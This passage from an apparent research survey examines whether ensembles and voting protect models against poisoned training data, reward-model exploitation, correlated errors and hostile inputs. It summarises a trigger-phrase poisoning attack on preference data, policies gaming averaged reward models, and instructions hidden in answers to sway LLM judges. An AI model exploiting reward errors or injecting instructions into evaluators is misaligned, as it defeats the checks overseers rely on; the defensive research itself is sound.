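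Averaging over copies can also provide a guarantee, an approach known as certified smoothing. Suppose every sample keeps a random 10% of the words and the attacker may replace five words. About 59% of the samples contain none of those five, so the attack can change at most 41% of the votes. If 95% of the samples originally voted for the right label, at least 54% still do, whatever the attacker writes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method, provided the defender draws enough samples to estimate the vote shares accurately. The drawback is that the model must classify texts with most of their words missing.

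### Voting against poisoned training data

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who tampers with the training data instead of the input. The defender splits the data into separate parts, trains one member on each part and takes a vote. Each poisoned example reaches only one member, and at worst it changes that member's vote, which narrows the winning answer's lead by two. If a vote among 20 members is 15 to 5, four poisoned examples can bring it to 11 to 9 but cannot overturn it. In general, the answer is safe from k poisoned examples if the lead is at least 2k + 1.

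Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended such guarantees from single labels to generated text. In one test, they trained 500 small language models, each on a different share of 50,000 examples of software agents choosing tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool call. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Running all 500 members one after another took about 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

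They also tried an actual attack on an ensemble of 20 members. The attack altered about 10% of the examples used to teach a model which answers people prefer, so that the model would mention a chosen name or topic whenever a trigger phrase appeared. For one target, it raised the frequency of these mentions by 35.7 percentage points in a single one-billion-parameter model but by only 1.49 points in the ensemble. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four targets and two settings for the randomness of the output.

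The guarantee works because few members train on poisoned data, but this may not be why the attack failed. With a tenth of the data poisoned, most or all of the 20 members probably trained on some poisoned examples. Each member also trained for only 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000, so the attack may have failed because the members had less time to learn the connection between trigger and target. Testing one member alone would have helped separate the effect of short training from that of voting.

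In both cases where voting gives a guarantee, the attacker can reach only some of the voters. A poisoned training example affects one member, and a replaced word appears in only some of the samples. The members of a seed ensemble all receive the same altered text, so an attack reaches every one of them. Ghitu and Wicker accordingly say that their guarantees do not cover attacks on the input at test time.

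### Combining weak defences

Another option is to combine different defences rather than different models, in the hope that one will catch an input that another misses. In *Adversarial Example Defense: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations on images. The first joined two ways of simplifying a picture, the second joined a general classifier with specialists for easily confused classes, and the third joined several detectors of adversarial images. Attackers who knew the defences defeated all three combinations with small changes to the images.

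The method was essentially a direct attack. If every component provides a score, the attacker can combine the scores into one objective and search for an input that all the components accept. Adding a component helps only if it rejects most of the inputs that the others would accept, and a weak defence fails to reject many of them.

### Adversarial training of the whole ensemble

Adversarial training changes how members respond to altered inputs, so it can reduce their shared weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues separated its effect from that of averaging by removing one part of their defence at a time. The table shows robust accuracy on film reviews. The middle column gives results for a version of GA that uses a language model to reject substitutes that do not fit the sentence.

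| Version of the defence | PWWS | GA, filtered | GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.4% | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| One mixed copy instead of 16 | 79.6% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| No adversarial training | 73.6% | 59.6% | 40.8% |
| Training on a smaller range of synonyms | 67.2% | 55.4% | 30.4% |

Under GA, the model lost one eighth of its robust accuracy without averaging and almost half without adversarial training. Undefended models scored 2% or less under the same attack, so adversarial training accounts for most of the gain. The experiment averaged copies of a text rather than separately trained members, and the attacks were not designed for this defence.

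Le and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger models. Adversarial training with small shifts of the embeddings raised average robust accuracy from 31% to 45% for a single BERT and from 21% to 44% for a single RoBERTa, but only from 24% to 27% for a convolutional network. In digit recognition, Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that adversarial training helped a single network far more than averaging twelve networks did.

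An ensemble can also train on examples built against its combined output, which are the ones a direct attack would find. Deng and Mu developed a method of this kind for images in 2023. It divides these examples among the members and focuses more on the inputs where the members do worst. It improved the robust accuracy of existing ensemble defences by up to 17%.

Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples is less effective. Rosenberg and colleagues added such examples to the training data of a single malware detector, which then caught 11.2% of the malware from an adaptive attack. An ensemble of nine detectors, each trained with such examples, caught 21.2%, compared with 19.7% for the plain seed ensemble. Averaging appears to help more than adversarial training in this comparison, but the ensembles faced the crude attack that targeted their members one after another, while the single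 detector faced an attack that followed its own gradients.

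## Votes and averages among large language models

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model several times just to average the copies, so they usually combine fine-tuned versions of one model or take a vote among models from different companies. Most tests of such ensembles measure ordinary mistakes, and in the few that involve deliberate attacks, it is unclear whether the attacks targeted the whole ensemble. Reward models are the main exception, because training a language model to maximize an averaged reward effectively searches for errors in that average.

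### Training a model against an averaged score

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, along with human judgements of which answer is better. If r is the score, the predicted probability that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where σ turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 for a difference of zero. Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model until its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

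Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model errs in its favour. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call this a "semi-adversarial dynamic". If developers average several reward models, the search targets the average, as a direct attack on an ensemble does. The penalty for drifting resembles the limit on how much an attacker may change. But answers that exploit the reward models' errors are not strictly adversarial examples, because nobody intends to fool the reward models and the language model writes new answers instead of altering existing ones.

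Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds with ensembles of five that differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on pairs of Reddit post summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 25 models disagreed more about answers that one of them had selected as best. Models with a different pretraining seed from the model that selected them rated these answers significantly lower than models with the same pretraining did, so shared pretraining had evidently led to shared errors.

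For best-of-n selection of summaries, the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original language model.

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Losses fell by about a seventh when the ensemble's members had different fine-tuning seeds and by about a third when they had different pretraining seeds. The larger reward model was trained on the same human judgements, so it may share some of the errors it was supposed to detect. PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those judgements, also rated both kinds of ensemble above single reward models.

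Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point. In some runs, the larger reward model's score fell even as the score used in training rose. This happened most often with single reward models, but also often with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members had different pretraining seeds, it happened only with the smallest reward models, although PaLM 2 detected more such failures.

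Eisenstein and colleagues also found five flaws in model outputs that even the more varied ensembles did not prevent. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of the answers were lists. After training, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

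A short calculation shows why averaging cannot stop such habits. If π₀ is the original language model, r̄ is the average score and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best possible result of training is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r̄(x, y)/λ)

The average score still contains any error that all members share. If λ is 0.1 and all members give lists an undeserved bonus of 0.3, training multiplies the odds of a list over an equally good answer in another format by e³, or about 20. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that ensembling works if the members' average is unbiased, and that otherwise training converges to whatever the biased average favours.

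This is the closest test of a seed ensemble of language models under direct optimization pressure. Ensembling helped, and it helped more when the members were pretrained separately, but training still led to exploitation of errors that the members shared. The models were small by present standards, and few developers could afford to pretrain each member separately at today's scale.

### Programs that fail the same tests

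Software engineers have long tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked whether programs written by language models share fewer failures.

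Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share an average of 1.2 failures. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected under independence.

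The next table shows how much voting helped. Reliability is the share of problems on which a program, or the vote, passes every test. The last two columns give the gain from voting as a share of the gain it would have produced if the programs had failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | Reliability | Share of possible gain, all combinations | Share of possible gain, one model only |
|---|---|---|---|
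| 1 | 0.88 | | |
| 3 | 0.90 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 44% | 24% |

If the failures had been independent, a vote among five would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95. Combining different models helped much more than varying the prompt or the programming language. Still, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

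Programs can also share a fault without failing the same tests. On one problem about the layout of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same flaw: they used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were. A vote could correct some of these errors, but someone who understood the flaw could presumably write inputs that trigger it in most of the programs.

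The tests included difficult inputs, but nobody searched for inputs that would defeat a particular vote, so these errors are natural rather than adversarial. Some of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, which the formula for expected failures ignores. The variation in difficulty helps explain the overlap, but it doesn't mean voting protects any better, because an attacker can choose the hard inputs.

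Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The average score for excess overlap, which is zero when failures are independent, rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of this rise comes from having about twice as many edge-case tests, since the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same.

### Mistakes that models from different companies share

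*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. The study first compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models, and pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

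Models with no known connection can still agree on wrong answers. On questions that both got wrong, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement linking the two models. They may have an undisclosed connection or very similar training data.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effective independent votes is

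k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This expression also appears under the square root in the averaging formula for gradients, except that φ here replaces the gradients' similarity. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. No number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. People may also disagree on some of these questions, but grouping the questions by human disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

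*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Task | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, MNLI questions (9 judges) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
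| Inference, SNLI questions (9 judges) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (9 judges) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law (15 models) | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison somewhat understates the value of voting, because users may not know in advance which model will do best. On the MNLI questions, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the vote was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on those questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on the SNLI questions. Voting gives some protection against choosing a poor model, as it did in the earlier three-model film review.

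Correlations between pairs of models do not fully determine how a group will behave. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so the correlation between each pair's errors is zero. All three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one on the rest, in which case a majority vote is wrong 25% of the time. Or none might be wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly two on the rest, in which case the vote is wrong 75% of the time.

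Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often all models fail together. This rate limits the accuracy of any vote, or of any system that picks one model's answer, because when every model is wrong there is no right answer to choose. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are few, and faulty reference answers may account for some of them, but Chen also found that the models failed together more often than predicted on programming tasks.

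Choosing models from different families reduces these shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of all false claims. If each model accepts 20%, independence gives 4%, a correlation of 0.36 gives 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 8.2%. Lowering the correlation by this much therefore removes only a small part of the overlap.

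Gorbett and colleagues observed a similar effect in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

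Mixing models can still be better than using one repeatedly. Chen found that a varied ensemble outperformed one with highly correlated errors when the individual models were similarly good. In the programming study, votes among different models also captured more of the possible gain than votes among programs from one model.

Averaging probabilities across companies' models is harder than voting, because each model has its own list of tokens. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of matching tokens between models. Averaging the best two models for each of six tasks gave mean scores of 61.6 to 65.4, and adding the third-best model lowered the mean for all four methods. Using only the best model for each task would have given 65.3. Giving less weight to tokens on which the models disagreed strongly raised the three-model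 averages to between 65.5 and 65.8. This reduces the effect of mismatched tokens, but it could not correct an error on which all the models agree. "Robust" in the paper's title refers to these mismatches and other noise, not to attacks.

### Detectors and judges that face hostile text

Two studies from 2026 tested mixtures of models on text written to mislead a model. The first, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), concerns detectors that try to recognise hostile prompts before they reach a chatbot. It tested mixtures of up to four language models, drawn from a set of five, on 929 prompts, 159 of them hostile. Each mixture was scored by F1, which balances the share of hostile prompts caught against the share of alarms that were correct. A mixture counted as an improvement only if it beat the best smaller combination of its members.

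| Models in the mixture | Mixtures tested | Improvements | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | | 0.880 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

The best mixture gained 0.021 over the best single model. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best of many mixtures using the same prompts they scored them on. An automated attacker wrote the hostile prompts to mislead public-service chatbots in Singapore and did not search for prompts that would evade the detectors. The study therefore shows that a well-chosen mixture can recognise somewhat more known attacks, but it does not measure resistance to an attacker who tries to evade the mixture.

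Committees of judges gave a much larger gain. A judge here is a language model that rates other models' answers, and an attacker can hide instructions in an answer to change its rating. Maloyan measured how often such attacks succeeded, with 200 attempts on each single model.

| Judge | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
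| Committee of 3 | 39.4% |
| Committee of 5 | 26.8% |
| Committee of 7 | 19.3% |

The larger committees resisted these attacks better than any of the single models tested. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant of the five single models, the gain was 3.5 percentage points for a committee of three, well within the margin of error, and 23.6 points for the committee of seven. The usual comparison gives the committee of seven a larger gain, 54.5 points, because it uses Gemma, the most vulnerable of the five.

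The attack searched for text that would mislead one target model, so the committee figures appear to measure resistance to transferred attacks rather than direct ones. The single judges faced attacks built against them, so the comparison favours the committees. The ensemble of nine malware detectors likewise did much better against transferred attacks than against an attacker who knew about the ensemble.

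Maloyan suggests that the committees worked because models with different architectures make different errors. The jury theorem cannot explain the result by itself, since Gemma was wrong more often than right under attack. In preliminary tests, committees of models from one family helped much less, which supports Maloyan's explanation. However, the attack reaches every member, unlike in the poisoning defences, so an attacker who could query the whole committee might still find text that misleads a majority.

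Models from different companies can still share weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that models with more similar internal representations tend to share jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. A fair test of an ensemble would search for inputs that fool its combined output and compare the result with a direct attack on its most resistant member, allowing the same number of attempts for each.
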